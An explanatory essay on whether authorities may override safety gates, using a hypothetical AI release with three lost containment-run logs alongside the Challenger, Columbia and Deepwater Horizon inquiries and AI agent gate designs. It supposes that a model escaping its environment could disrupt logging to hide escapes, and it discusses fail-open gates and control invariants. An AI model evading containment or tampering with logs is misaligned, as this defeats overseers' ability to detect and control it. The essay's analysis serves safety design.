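# Whether an authority may override a safety gate, and what happens to the safety finding when it does

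## What a safety gate decides and what an override changes

A safety gate is a checkpoint that blocks an action until someone has shown that stated safety conditions are met. AI developers use gates to decide whether a new model is ready for release, and some AI systems contain smaller gates that check single actions, such as a change to a customer's booking. Each check ends in a verdict of pass, fail or unresolved. An override occurs when an authority, such as a director or a committee, allows an action that the gate has not passed. People disagree about when, if ever, an authority may do this, and about whether the verdict should then stay as it was or change to match the decision.

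In a hypothetical case, an AI developer requires 40 clean, fully logged containment runs before it releases a model. In each run, testers check whether the model stays inside a closed computing environment, and the run is clean if it does. Thirty-seven runs are clean, but the developer has lost the logs of the other three, so nobody can tell how those went. The director wants to go ahead with a limited 14-day release.

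The request raises separate questions about what the tests found and what the developer may now do. Even if the tests came out perfectly, the director could still lack the authority to release anything. The company's rules could also give the director full authority to go ahead when the tests were inconclusive.

### Findings and decisions

Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) provides terms for this split. Austin argued that people often do things by speaking rather than describe them. For example, someone who says "I bet you sixpence" in the right circumstances makes a bet. The book's last lecture sorts such acts into five classes, two of which matter for gates. A verdictive delivers a finding based on evidence or reasons, as when a jury convicts or a doctor diagnoses. An exercitive uses a power, for example to order, grant, pardon, veto or authorise, and Austin calls it "a decision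 that something is to be so". In his example, "It is yours" is a verdict about ownership, while "You shall have it" is an executive act. Assessing damages and awarding them differ in the same way.

The testers' statement that 37 runs were clean and three are unknown is a verdictive, a statement that gives a finding, and it can be mistaken about the runs. The director's "release it for 14 days" is an exercitive, a statement that exercises a power. It can be unwise or exceed the director's powers, but it cannot be mistaken about the runs because it makes no claim about them.

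The distinction between a finding and a decision is less clear when the speaker's office gives a verdict the power to change things. When an umpire gives a batsman out, the batsman is out, even if the umpire saw badly. A director with the final say could perhaps make a model "pass" in the same way for the purposes of the developer's paperwork. But the rules of cricket create the status of being out and leave it to the umpire, while no rule of the developer's makes a model stay inside its environment. On Austin's account, even the umpire's call purports to be correct on the evidence and is not a decision in favour of one side. A director who writes "pass" because the company needs the release is presenting a decision as a finding.

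The word "approved" can mean that a check succeeded or that someone gave permission to proceed. *Reaching a Verdict* (Sood, 2023) describes how American criminal juries normally return a general verdict, which consists only of "guilty" or "not guilty"; a special verdict would require them to first confirm their findings of fact on each element of the law. A release record containing only the word "approved" resembles a general verdict, because a later reader cannot tell from it whether the testers saw 40 clean runs or 37.

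Engineers can build systems in which a gate's finding does not determine whether an action is allowed. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports an experiment on AI agents that carry out tasks such as cancelling reservations, under four settings that differ only in their gates. The first has no gate. In the second, a verifier checks the agent's proposed change, and the system records any failure but carries out the change anyway. The third gives the agent up to two attempts to correct a failing change, then carries out the last draft even if it still fails. Only the fourth stops the episode when a draft keeps failing. The same "fail" can therefore appear in the record whether or not the action went ahead.

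### Authority to permit and authority to be believed

If a finding and a decision are different acts, they may require different kinds of authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates theoretical from practical authority. A theoretical authority, such as a doctor making a diagnosis, gives other people a reason to believe something. A practical authority issues directives, which give people a reason to act. Many accounts of practical authority rely on the idea of a normative power, which is the ability to change people's rights or duties by following some procedure. Consent is an everyday example, as when an owner agrees to lend a bicycle and gives the borrower a permission they did not have before.

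The director's power to release a model, if the director has one, is of this practical kind. Signing the form can turn a forbidden release into a permitted one, but it gives nobody a reason to think that the three lost runs were clean. People have reason to believe what the testers report about the runs, though the testers may have no power to release anything. One person can hold both kinds of authority. If a director spent ten years building containment environments, the director's opinion about the lost logs may deserve consideration because of that experience rather than because of the power to release the model.

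Some philosophers would challenge this contrast. *Theoretical Anarchism* (2014) argues that most epistemologists tacitly deny that anyone has an authority over belief closely analogous to practical authority, and that unless the two cases differ in some relevant way, we should be sceptical of both kinds of authority or neither. So a person who thinks that directors can bind their staff to act may have to accept that somebody can bind them to believe. Even if the argument succeeds, it gives the director little support, because it leaves open who has authority over belief and does not show that running a company confers it on technical questions.

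Practical authority has limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a manager who can decide what employees do at work, even when they think another task would be more efficient, but whose authority may not extend to overriding objections that the task is dangerous or immoral. Whether a director's authority covers a risk to people outside the company is the same kind of question.

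### Pass, fail and unresolved

A pass means the evidence shows that the stated condition holds, and a fail means the evidence shows that it does not. A verdict is unresolved when the evidence shows neither, or when nobody completed a required check. People who test telecommunications equipment use the same scheme. ETSI's *Testing, Interoperability and Technical Quality*, a list of terms from a European standards body, defines a test verdict as a statement of "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive", with "inconclusive" reserved for results that allow neither of the others. In ETSI's *LibCommon_VerdictControl*, a library for writing tests, an error produces a fail and a timeout produces an inconclusive verdict.

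A pass rate does not show whether missing runs were counted as failures or left out, so the third verdict should not be treated as a point on a scale between the other two. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a gate that uses such a scale. An agent that passes at least 95 per cent of its simulated tests is "approved", and one below 80 per cent is "rejected". One in between is "conditional", a weak pass that an operator with the right clearance must review before deployment. If the three lost runs in the example count as failures, the model scores 37 out of 40, or 92.5 per cent, and is "conditional". It would get the same score if the testers had watched it break out three times. If the developer leaves the lost runs out, the model scores 37 out of 37 and is "approved".

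The weak-pass reading still has some merit. Suppose every run is an independent trial with the same chance *p* of an escape. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives the usual 95 per cent upper limit on *p*. The limit is about 7.2 per cent for 40 clean runs and about 7.8 per cent for 37. On these assumptions, losing three runs hardly weakens the test, and a rule that required 37 runs from the start would have been almost as good.

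The calculation, however, depends on why the logs are missing. It stands if a disk failed at random. But if a model that leaves its environment can also disrupt the logging, the lost runs are the ones most likely to contain an escape. The other 37 runs cannot show what happened in them, because those are the runs in which the logging worked. In the worst case, the model escaped in three of the 40 runs. Until someone finds out what happened to the logs, the developer does not know which situation it is in, which is a different kind of uncertainty from having a slightly small sample.

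Some recent designs for release gates withhold release when evidence is missing. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), which concerns the evaluation of AI agents, the gate first checks whether the record is complete. An incomplete record leads to a hold whatever the scores are, so two systems with identical scores can receive different outcomes. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), which concerns systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, has a principle it calls "no implicit pass". Under this principle, missing evidence can lead to "not evaluable" or to review by a person, but never to release.

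*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents, comes close to treating missing evidence as a fail. It has three verdicts, PASS, REJECT and INCAPACITY, but a gate can return INCAPACITY only when someone has invoked it incorrectly or when one of a designated set of files is missing or unreadable. If the agent under test submits empty or malformed work, the gate returns REJECT, on the reasoning that "there was nothing to check" is already an answer. By the same reasoning, the developer would fail with no uncertainty remaining, because the rule required 40 fully logged runs and the developer has not produced them.

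The developer has plainly not met the rule, and the gate should stay shut. But the rule exists to settle whether the model stays inside its environment, and without the lost logs nobody can tell. Recording a fail would mean claiming an escape that nobody saw. It would also send the engineers to repair the model, when the obvious next step is to repeat three runs with working logs. The worry behind the stricter view is still reasonable, because if "unresolved" brought any advantage over "fail", a team with a bad run would have a motive to lose the log. The remedy is to make the gate fail closed, which means that it blocks the action when a check fails, is missing or cannot run.

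Some gates are "fail-open", meaning that they allow an action if their own code fails. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a set of such gates for AI agents, where the system logs the error and carries on. The stated reason is to avoid new false blocks, which is sensible enough in an experiment on whether gates help. But an unresolved check then has the same effect as a pass, without anyone having decided that it should. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that teams inject the failures a gate is supposed to handle and check whether it still works.

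Laudan (2010), in *Need Verdicts Come in Pairs?*, noted that the vast majority of legal systems take a two-verdict scheme for granted, and questioned whether it is optimal. Scotland was for centuries the best-known exception, with "guilty", "not guilty" and "not proven". Whiteley, in *The Three-Verdict Problem*, finds eight plausible meanings for "not proven" and proposes that jurors convict if they believe the accused committed the crime, return "not guilty" if they believe the accused did not, and return "not proven" if they believe neither. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, points out that "not proven" had the same official outcome as "not guilty", since the accused went free, although the social meaning could differ. A release gate that blocks on both "fail" and "unresolved" also gives two findings the same consequence, but it treats the unresolved case like a failure, whereas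 Scottish courts treated it like an acquittal.

According to FindLaw's *Verdict*, a compromise verdict is an impermissible one in which jurors who cannot agree on liability settle on an award of damages instead. A short release based on a "partial pass" would be a similar compromise, with a smaller release substituted for the missing safety finding. Promotion here means recording or treating a verdict as stronger than its evidence supports, though release engineers also use the word for moving a system forward.

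*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) finds that language models used as judges under-use verdicts that neither support nor reject a claim, even when their instructions allow them. It suggests that the judge should still give the verdict, but a separate controller should decide whether to authorise any commitment based on it. The paper argues for this separation but does not test whether it improves results.

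A verdict's status (pass, fail or unresolved) is distinct from what anyone may then do, and it needs its own name. One possible name is "verdict modality". The phrase appears to have no settled use in print, since searches of preprint archives, Wikipedia and the wider web found no work that uses it. Linguists use "modality" for the ways speakers mark something as possible, necessary or real. In AI research the word usually refers to a type of input. *MM-SCALE* (2026), for instance, sorts models' moral verdicts by whether they rest on text, an image or both.

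The closest parallel comes from risk management. In *The Epistemic Risk of Risk*, Assa (2026) uses the symbols of modal logic to describe an institution's stance towards a claim *p*. K*p* stands for assurance-grade knowledge, good enough for certification or a board's signature. B*p* stands for a working commitment, on which the institution may act while assurance is incomplete. Assa warns that treating every working commitment as knowledge would over-certify the institution's position, which is very close to the objection to promotion. However, Assa's claims are mostly that a risk is real, and the working commitments support precautions such as monitoring or temporary restrictions, whereas the director wants to override a precaution on incomplete assurance.

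### Overriding to stop and overriding to proceed

The direction of an override matters because the word has two nearly opposite uses, to stop an action and to let one proceed. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, calls for every system to have a human override that lets a patient or clinician stop its output from taking clinical effect without human review. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), on AI systems that act in physical settings, describes a "Human Override Interface" through which a person can approve a high-risk request so that it goes ahead. In its experiment, the system blocked every unapproved high-risk request with the interface in place and let every one through when the experimenters removed it. The approvals were drawn at random, so the experiment tested the mechanism but not how well people would use it.

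A duty to let people stop a system does not imply a power to override its release gate. A developer could meet the duty in full by giving every engineer a stop button, even if nobody could bypass the gate. The reasons for letting people stop a system also do not justify letting them override the gate. People want to be able to stop a system, even without proof of a fault, because it may go wrong in ways its designers did not foresee. An override to proceed removes a protection, and an unresolved verdict lacks the evidence that would justify removing it.

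Some systems build the asymmetry into their voting rules. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026), on AI control of wireless networks, describes a system in which several automatic verifiers vote on an action. One veto rejects the action, approval requires a yes from every verifier, and any other result, including no votes at all, sends the decision to a human.

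Stopping is not always the safe choice. Halting a ventilator or withholding a correct diagnosis can hurt someone, and in such cases the burden of justification may shift. That shift depends on the action in question, and the two powers remain separate. Discussions of Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act can easily blur this distinction. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) summarizes the article as requiring high-risk systems to let a designated person oversee, question and override their output. The power to override a system's output does not by itself include the power to override a condition that a developer has placed on its own releases.

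### Three senses of "lawfully"

Whether a director may "lawfully" override a gate can mean three things. The first is whether public law (statutes, regulations and the courts) allows it. The second is whether the organisation's own rules allow it. The developer's policy may give this power to the director, to a committee, or to nobody. The answers to the first two questions can differ, since a release may break the company's policy without breaking any statute, or follow the policy and still be illegal.

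The third sense is legitimacy in the eyes of those who bear the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many theorists outside political philosophy call an authority legitimate when the people under it mostly accept it, whereas political philosophers usually ask whether it has the right to rule, accepted or not. The third sense is closer to acceptance than to a right to rule, but the people who bear the risk of a release may be users or strangers who are not under the director's authority.

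Their silence is little evidence of consent. The same entry lists the philosopher A. John Simmons's conditions for treating silence as consent: everyone must understand that it counts as consent, it must be clear how and when to consent, consenting must not be difficult, and the consequences of dissent must not be too harmful. People who have never heard of the three lost logs cannot meet the first condition, let alone the rest. A release could therefore be lawful in the first two senses but have no standing in the third.

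There are three competing positions on what an authority may do in such a case. Under the strictest, some safety conditions are hard invariants that no person, vote or emergency procedure may set aside, so the developer could not release the model until it had its 40 logged runs. Under the second, the accountable exception, a named person could authorise the 14 days if they gave a reason, limited the scope, set the end date and faced a later review. Under the third, an authority may permit the release, but the recorded verdict on containment remains "unresolved" until someone produces the missing evidence.

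## The case for gates that no authority can override

The strictest position treats some safety conditions as hard invariants, which no authority may override. Its supporters can accept that most directors mean well and still object to giving them the option to bypass the gate, because of how that option affects everyone who works with the gate.

The people who can override a gate are usually also responsible for the schedule and the budget. In the hypothetical case of the 40 containment runs, a delay would probably hurt the director who would approve the 14-day release more than anyone else. The developer wrote its rule before it was under pressure to release, when it could foresee that it might later want to release a model on incomplete evidence. If the director is allowed to waive the rule, the decision goes back to someone under the pressure that the developer foresaw.

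An exception can also change behaviour before anyone uses it. If the engineers know that the director can approve the model anyway, they have less reason to repair the logging and repeat the three runs, since a well-written request may take less time. They must repeat the runs to proceed if nobody can override the gate. Thomas Schelling similarly argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who cannot concede is often in a stronger position than one who can.

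The two possible mistakes also differ in how easily they can be undone. Wrongly blocking a release delays the developer, but if a wrongly released model escapes and copies itself to other machines, nobody may be able to recall it. Suppose that each day of waiting causes a loss *c*, that the missing evidence takes *n* days to collect and would reveal any danger, and that a release today has a chance *p* of causing an irreversible loss *L*. Waiting is then better whenever *nc* < *pL*. When *L* is very large, this holds even for a small *p*, and people in a hurry are badly placed to judge how small *p* is.

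Finally, each exception that ends well looks like evidence that the gate was too strict. If a certain kind of release had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, about nine in ten such releases would still end well, and the director would seem to have been right to allow them.

These claims can be tested against official inquiries into three accidents. In each accident, people went ahead while a safety question was open, and the record eventually showed the question as settled.

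### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed in one of the two solid rocket boosters. The contractor Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had classified the O-rings since 1982 as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the vehicle.

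In June 1985 Thiokol inspected a nozzle joint from an earlier flight and found that the main O-ring had never sealed and that gas had eroded the second ring behind it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded with a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, an open problem this serious held up launches until engineers had resolved it or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy then waived the constraint for every flight that followed, including six in a row before Challenger. The top two levels of shuttle management did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

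The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident also traced what happened to the record. In December 1985 Thiokol proposed closing the problem, although its own task force was still looking for a fix. When the commission's chairman asked Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had first written to request the closure, why he had done so, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986 an entry in Marshall's tracking system marked the problem as closed. Mulloy called the entry an error and said it was why the constraint did not come up in the readiness review. Challenger therefore flew, in the commission's words, "without any record of a waiver, or even of an explicit constraint".

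On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA in a teleconference not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight. Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, explained that cold hardened the rings and slowed their sealing, but admitted he could not quantify the danger. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" at the recommendation, and Mulloy objected that the proposed limit might delay the launch until April.

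Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against launching until, as Boisjoly put it, he could not get anybody to listen. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision. When Thiokol rejoined the call, it told NASA that the data were inconclusive and recommended launching.

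Thiokol normally had to show that the boosters were ready to fly, but that evening, Lund later explained, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". When engineers must prove danger rather than readiness, an unresolved question no longer blocks the launch. The managers could therefore reverse their advice without settling how the O-rings would behave in the cold.

The written record of the decision was a telefax recommending launch, signed by the Thiokol manager Joe Kilminster. The officials who gave the final approval never heard about the engineers' objections, and the launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known of the 53°F limit. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

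The evidence supports the claim about pressure. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer, although Mason testified that the remarks from Marshall made little difference to him. But the evening also exposed a weakness in the strict position, which is that if nobody can override a gate, the people who supply its verdict may come under more pressure than before. Hardy had said that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so for a while that advice worked as a veto, and nobody at Marshall proposed to override it. Thiokol came under pressure to change the advice instead, and once it withdrew the advice, Marshall had no veto to override.

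Mulloy also argued that the shuttle had flown successfully 24 times under the existing launch rules. Twenty-four safe flights put the 95 per cent upper limit on the chance of disaster at about 12 per cent per flight, by the calculation used earlier for the containment runs. The six flights under waiver, taken alone, put it at about 39 per cent. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, because each safe flight became a reason to lower the standard a little.

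Even those limits assume that every flight faced similar conditions, and the cold made this one different. On the evening before the launch, the managers compared temperatures only for flights with O-ring damage, which showed no pattern. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had compared them with the undamaged flights, although NASA already had the data. Damage had occurred on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest was about one in 300.

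The shuttle's history also gives some support to the claim that exceptions weaken the motive to find answers. In April 1984 NASA headquarters asked for a formal review of the joints, and the final response came in August 1985. That October a Thiokol manager began a report on the delays to the O-ring task force with the word "HELP!" The shuttle kept flying throughout. A firm stop might not have brought a faster fix, since the task force also faced ordinary problems of staffing and paperwork, but it would have given NASA and Thiokol a much stronger reason to provide the staff.

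### Columbia and the normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied these decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and called the pattern the "normalisation of deviance". It begins when a part behaves in a way its design did not allow for. Engineers analyse the problem and conclude that the risk is acceptable. The next flight returns safely, and they judge the next anomaly against the behaviour they have already accepted. After several small steps, they may accept something that would have horrified them at the start.

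The O-rings fit this description. The original designers expected no erosion. When erosion appeared, Thiokol calculated that it could reach at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, which left a margin of about 5 per cent. In June 1985, Thiokol inspected a joint in which a ring had lost 0.171 inches. NASA blamed the way technicians had tested that joint for leaks, changed the procedure and continued to fly.

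Vaughan's explanation only partly supports hard invariants. She argued that the managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, including those for accepting risk, rather than cynically breaking its rules to meet a schedule. If she is right, a ban on overriding the rules would have missed much of the problem, because the managers' idea of what satisfied the rules had changed. A supporter of invariants can reply that a fixed limit that nobody could revise between flights would have stopped the drift at the first sign of erosion.

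Government Executive's *What Went Wrong* (2003) lists the normalisation of deviance among the subjects investigators studied in both shuttle accidents. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after liftoff and broken open the left wing, as *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* recounts.

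According to NASA's list of their findings, the investigators concluded that the agency did not fully understand what caused foam loss on almost all flights. They also found, in a passage reproduced by Spaceflight Now, that NASA's tools could not adequately assess the damage debris might cause. The shuttle's design requirements prohibited dangerous debris, yet foam had struck the vehicle repeatedly. In October 2002, a piece from the same part of the tank hit one of the boosters. Programme managers did not classify this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required them to resolve it before the next launch. The readiness review for that launch recorded the tank as safe to fly, with no new concerns.

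The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traced this acceptance to the organisation as a whole. One cause it identified was reliance on past success instead of testing to find out why systems did not meet their requirements. A team that reviewed the shuttle in 1999 had already warned NASA about this habit and about flaws in how it tracked problems and waivers.

By then waivers had become normal in the programme. The board counted 4,222 components in the most critical category. Of these, 3,233 had waivers, and more than 36 per cent of those waivers had gone ten years without review. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* reports that several safety groups thought NASA was more likely to waive a requirement than to fix the problem. Most of the waivers in force in 2003 dated from a purge after the loss of Challenger.

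These figures fit the claim that when an exception is available, people use it instead of doing the work to meet the rule. But with more than three-quarters of the most critical components under waiver, a ban on waivers would have grounded the shuttle, perhaps for good, unless NASA rewrote the requirements so that the existing parts met them. That would have eliminated the waivers without making anything safer. A supporter of invariants may think that grounding the shuttle was the right answer, but NASA would have been tempted to rewrite the requirements.

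### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, workers on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon were preparing to leave an oil well that BP operated in the Gulf of Mexico. They first had to use a negative pressure test to check that the cement at the bottom was keeping oil and gas out. In this test, a crew lowers the pressure inside the well, closes the well and watches the gauges. If the pressure stays at zero, the cement is holding, and if it rises, something may be leaking in.

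The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill reconstructed the test in *Deep Water* (2011). The crew released the pressure in the drill pipe several times, and each time it came back, finally reaching 1,400 pounds per square inch. A supervisor from Transocean, which owned the rig, attributed this to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid above a rubber seal pressed on the fluid below. BP's representatives asked for another test on a second pipe, called the kill line, and no fluid flowed from it for 30 minutes. They accepted the second test as a success, although the drill pipe led to the same well and its pressure was still 1,400 pounds per square inch. The crew then began replacing the heavy drilling mud with seawater. The well blew out that night and 11 workers died.

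The test left unresolved why the two pipes gave different readings. The people running it settled the question by choosing which reading to count, and from then on they treated the well as sound, although the higher reading was still in the rig's instrument data. The commission found that neither the federal regulator nor the industry had a standard procedure for interpreting the test, and that federal rules did not require the test.

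No authority overrode a gate on the rig, because the crew believed they had passed it. A rule against removing the mud without a successful test would have changed nothing that evening. A written criterion, such as requiring the pressure to stay at zero on both pipes, might have made a difference. Even then, someone would have had to report the 1,400 pounds of pressure as a failure while colleagues offered a reason to ignore it. The accident therefore supports strict criteria more clearly than it supports a ban on overrides.

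### Gates that block by default

Engineers who design controls for AI agents have tried to build some of this strictness into software. They usually start with a gate that fails closed, as OpenAI does in its Control Room. Many add deny-precedence, meaning that if one rule forbids an action and another permits it, the software blocks the action, whichever rule it reads first.

*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a system of this kind for AI agents in businesses. An agent may propose an action, such as installing software or sending data outside the company, but a separate program decides whether the action can proceed. That program follows fixed rules and does not need a language model to decide.

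Let *x* be a proposed action, together with the details of who wants it, why, when and on what evidence. *Q*(*x*) is the set of rules that apply to it, and each rule *q* in the set has an outcome *d*(*q*), which is allow, review or deny. *G*(*x*) equals 1 if all the required evidence is present and acceptable, and 0 otherwise. The decision *D*(*x*) is then:

- *D*(*x*) = deny, if *d*(*q*) = deny for at least one *q* in *Q*(*x*);
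- *D*(*x*) = review, if no rule denies the action but *d*(*q*) = review for at least one *q*, or *G*(*x*) = 0, or *Q*(*x*) is empty;
- *D*(*x*) = allow, in every other case.

Any prohibition blocks the action. If there is no prohibition, the action goes to a person when a rule calls for review, evidence is missing, or no rule covers the case. The program allows the action only if none of these conditions applies.

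The evidence also has to be of the right type, so ten weak documents cannot replace one missing approval. If the AI developer in the example required logs for all 40 runs, the 37 good logs could not make up for the other three, so *G*(*x*) would be 0 and the program would send the release to a reviewer. If the developer had instead written a rule that denied any release with fewer than 40 logs, no permissive rule could override it, including one that recognised the director's signature. The director would have to get the prohibition changed, and the system would record which version of the policy applied to each decision.

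In a test on 60,000 artificial cases, the system never allowed an action it should have stopped. A smaller test used 150 cases, based on European and Austrian regulation, that two people had judged independently. The rule-based systems were more cautious than the people, and a language model came closer to the human answers. Refusing to guess thus made the rule-based systems less useful, but a language model's closer agreement with people does not make it safe as the final authority.

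Liu (2026), in *LERA*, argues more generally that no automated system should be able to act until a judgment about whether it should act is complete. Liu says most systems execute by default, with human approval or an emergency stop as an addition that people can skip. In LERA, one layer forms the judgment, using rules, algorithms or people, and a separate gate blocks every route to action until it receives a valid signal from that layer. Liu compares the gate to a circuit breaker, which carries no current until somebody closes it. In symbols, an execution *E* is defined only if the gate's authorisation *G*(*J*) of a judgment *J* exists.

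LERA's gate would stop a system from acting until a required check is complete, but it would let a bad judgment through. Liu expressly sets aside the question of whether the judgment is correct. Before Challenger's launch, the managers formed a judgment, signed it and sent it through the proper channel, so the gate would have opened. It would also have opened for the pressure test on Deepwater Horizon, for the same reason.

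Engineers can also try to prove that a gate cannot be bypassed. In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, Soni (2026) did this for an AI agent system by model checking. Soni built simplified models of parts of the system, each consisting of possible states and the permitted moves between them. A program then checked every reachable state and confirmed that certain invariants, or conditions that must always hold, were true in all of them.

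Two of these models have 273 reachable states each. One covers the agent's memory, and one of its invariants is that when the system forgets a fact, it also deletes everything derived from that fact. The other covers the agent's use of tools, and one of its requirements is that the agent never calls a tool without a single-use token from the control system. Another model covers the basic control system. It has 291 states and shows that no action can bypass the control system.

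A program that always reports success would produce the same results, so Soni also gave the checker deliberately broken models. In one, the system could forget a fact without deleting what it had derived from that fact. The checker rejected all of them and returned the shortest route to each violation.

Within the models, these results are stronger than those of ordinary testing because they show that no sequence of permitted moves can lead to a violation. They do not prove that the actual software behaves like the models. To narrow that gap, Soni replayed a million artificial records of legal behaviour through the model of the control system, which accepted them all and rejected a hand-made bypass. The checks also leave out larger configurations and the learned component that estimates how risky an action is. If that component rated a dangerous action as harmless, the control system could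 issue a token and every invariant would still hold. Soni acknowledges these limits and that all the results come from the project's own tests.

The invariant guarantees that every action goes through the gate, and people remain in charge of what the gate allows. The system may tighten its own policy without approval, but a person must approve any change that loosens it.

### Replies to the strict position

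The Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked NASA to create an independent technical authority responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements "and all waivers to them". The journalist Warwick quotes board member Stephen Turcotte on the reason: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board did not recommend abolishing waivers, although it had more reason than most to do so.

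Because people under pressure judge exceptions poorly, this remedy gives the decision to people whose budget and careers do not depend on the launch. They can still waive requirements that are out of date or stricter than safety needs. The board separately wanted an independent safety function with the power to halt launch preparations. An earlier task force had suggested giving such a function one of "three keys" to flight certification, with NASA and its contractor holding the other two. That key would let its holder stop a launch, whereas control over waivers includes the power to let one proceed.

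NASA's history gives some reason to doubt that independence lasts. After the Challenger accident, the presidential commission called for a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office in 1986, but its head did not receive that authority, and safety staff still depended on other programmes for money. Government auditors reported in 1990 that NASA still lacked an independent and effective safety organisation, and the board that investigated the Columbia accident found the same problems in 2003. A supporter of hard invariants could argue that the power to grant waivers tends to return to the people who want them, though an organisation that can neglect its safety office for 17 years can also neglect or rewrite an invariant.

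NASA set up technical authorities after Columbia, and their first serious test came in 2006. Before a flight of the shuttle Discovery, the chief engineer and the head of safety both declared themselves "no-go" because foam might still come off parts of the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials wrote their dissent on the flight certificate. Discovery returned safely, but that alone is weak evidence that Griffin was right. Unlike the senior managers before Challenger's launch, he knew about the objection when he decided, and later readers could see that the officials had never withdrawn it.

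NASA's later rules require the technical authorities to agree to decisions that leave a safety risk in place. When a decision puts people's lives at risk, those people or their representatives must also formally consent. An astronaut can consent, but most of the people an AI release might harm cannot.

A different reply draws on threshold deontology. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing one innocent person to save two others, are wrong even when they would lead to a better result overall. Threshold deontologists, such as Michael Moore, think a rule against such an act binds only until the harm from keeping it reaches a threshold. Applied to gates, this means that even a very strong rule against releasing an unproven model should yield if, say, the model were the only means of preventing a far greater catastrophe.

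Larry Alexander, in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), objected that any particular value of the threshold *T* looks arbitrary. If it were 1,000 lives, an act forbidden with 999 people in danger would become permissible with 1,000. Some legal rules avoid this problem by having no threshold, such as the absolute prohibition of torture in human rights law. For most safety rules, though, some harm would probably be large enough to justify an exception.

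Even if some emergencies justify an exception, it does not follow that an organisation should give someone the power to make one. Suppose that one request in 1,000 comes from a genuine emergency beyond the threshold, and that the authority recognises every genuine emergency but wrongly sees one in 2 per cent of the other cases. It would grant about 21 overrides, and about 20 of them would be mistakes. A rule without exceptions would do better unless refusing the one genuine request did more than 20 times as much harm as an average mistaken override. These numbers are invented, but a threshold deontologist can consistently support a gate with no override on this reasoning. That support should end if an emergency could be so terrible that refusing the one genuine request would do more harm than all the mistaken overrides combined.

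A further objection is that an invariant may contain the wrong condition, in which case the gate produces the same error every time. NASA's leak checks are an example. Technicians forced air into each booster joint before launch to check that it had sealed, and from early 1984 they raised the pressure in the main joints to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure made the test more reliable, but it also blew holes in the protective putty, through which hot gas could reach the O-rings. Only one main joint had shown O-ring damage in the first nine flights, but after the change more than half of the missions had damage in these joints. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 to 56 and then to 88 per cent as the pressure increased. Nevertheless, a briefing in August 1985 concluded that the shuttle was safe to fly as long as every joint passed the 200-pound test.

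A gate with the wrong condition can also let danger through. On the night before Challenger's launch, Mulloy said that the booster met its 40°F requirement, which he took to mean the average temperature of the fuel, then 55°F. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager, called that reading asinine, since such a large mass of fuel would barely cool even after hours at 100 degrees below zero. A gate that nobody could override would have passed Challenger if it had used Mulloy's reading. Gates can also do harm by blocking when they shouldn't, as hospitals have found with computer systems that refuse to let doctors continue.

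Allowing exceptions only partly solves this problem. An override that lets an action proceed can correct a gate that blocks too much, but a gate that lets a dangerous action through can only be corrected by an override that stops the action. Someone also has to be able to change a faulty condition. If the director can do so just before a release, the invariant offers little protection. A developer could require every change to go through an independent group and apply only to later releases.

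The rule about 40 containment runs is a fairly good candidate for an invariant. The developer can tell whether it has 40 complete logs and can quickly repeat any missing runs. The case would be weaker if it could not repeat the runs, or if waiting for them left people exposed to a danger that the model could prevent.

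## The case for exceptions that a named person answers for

The rule about 40 containment runs becomes harder to defend if waiting puts people in danger. Suppose criminals are using a software flaw to shut down hospitals, the new model can find and repair the flaw, and the developer cannot repeat the three lost runs for a month. The director now has a reason unrelated to the company's schedule for releasing the model. Supporters of accountable exceptions want the rules to let the director release the model in such a case and answer for the decision afterwards.

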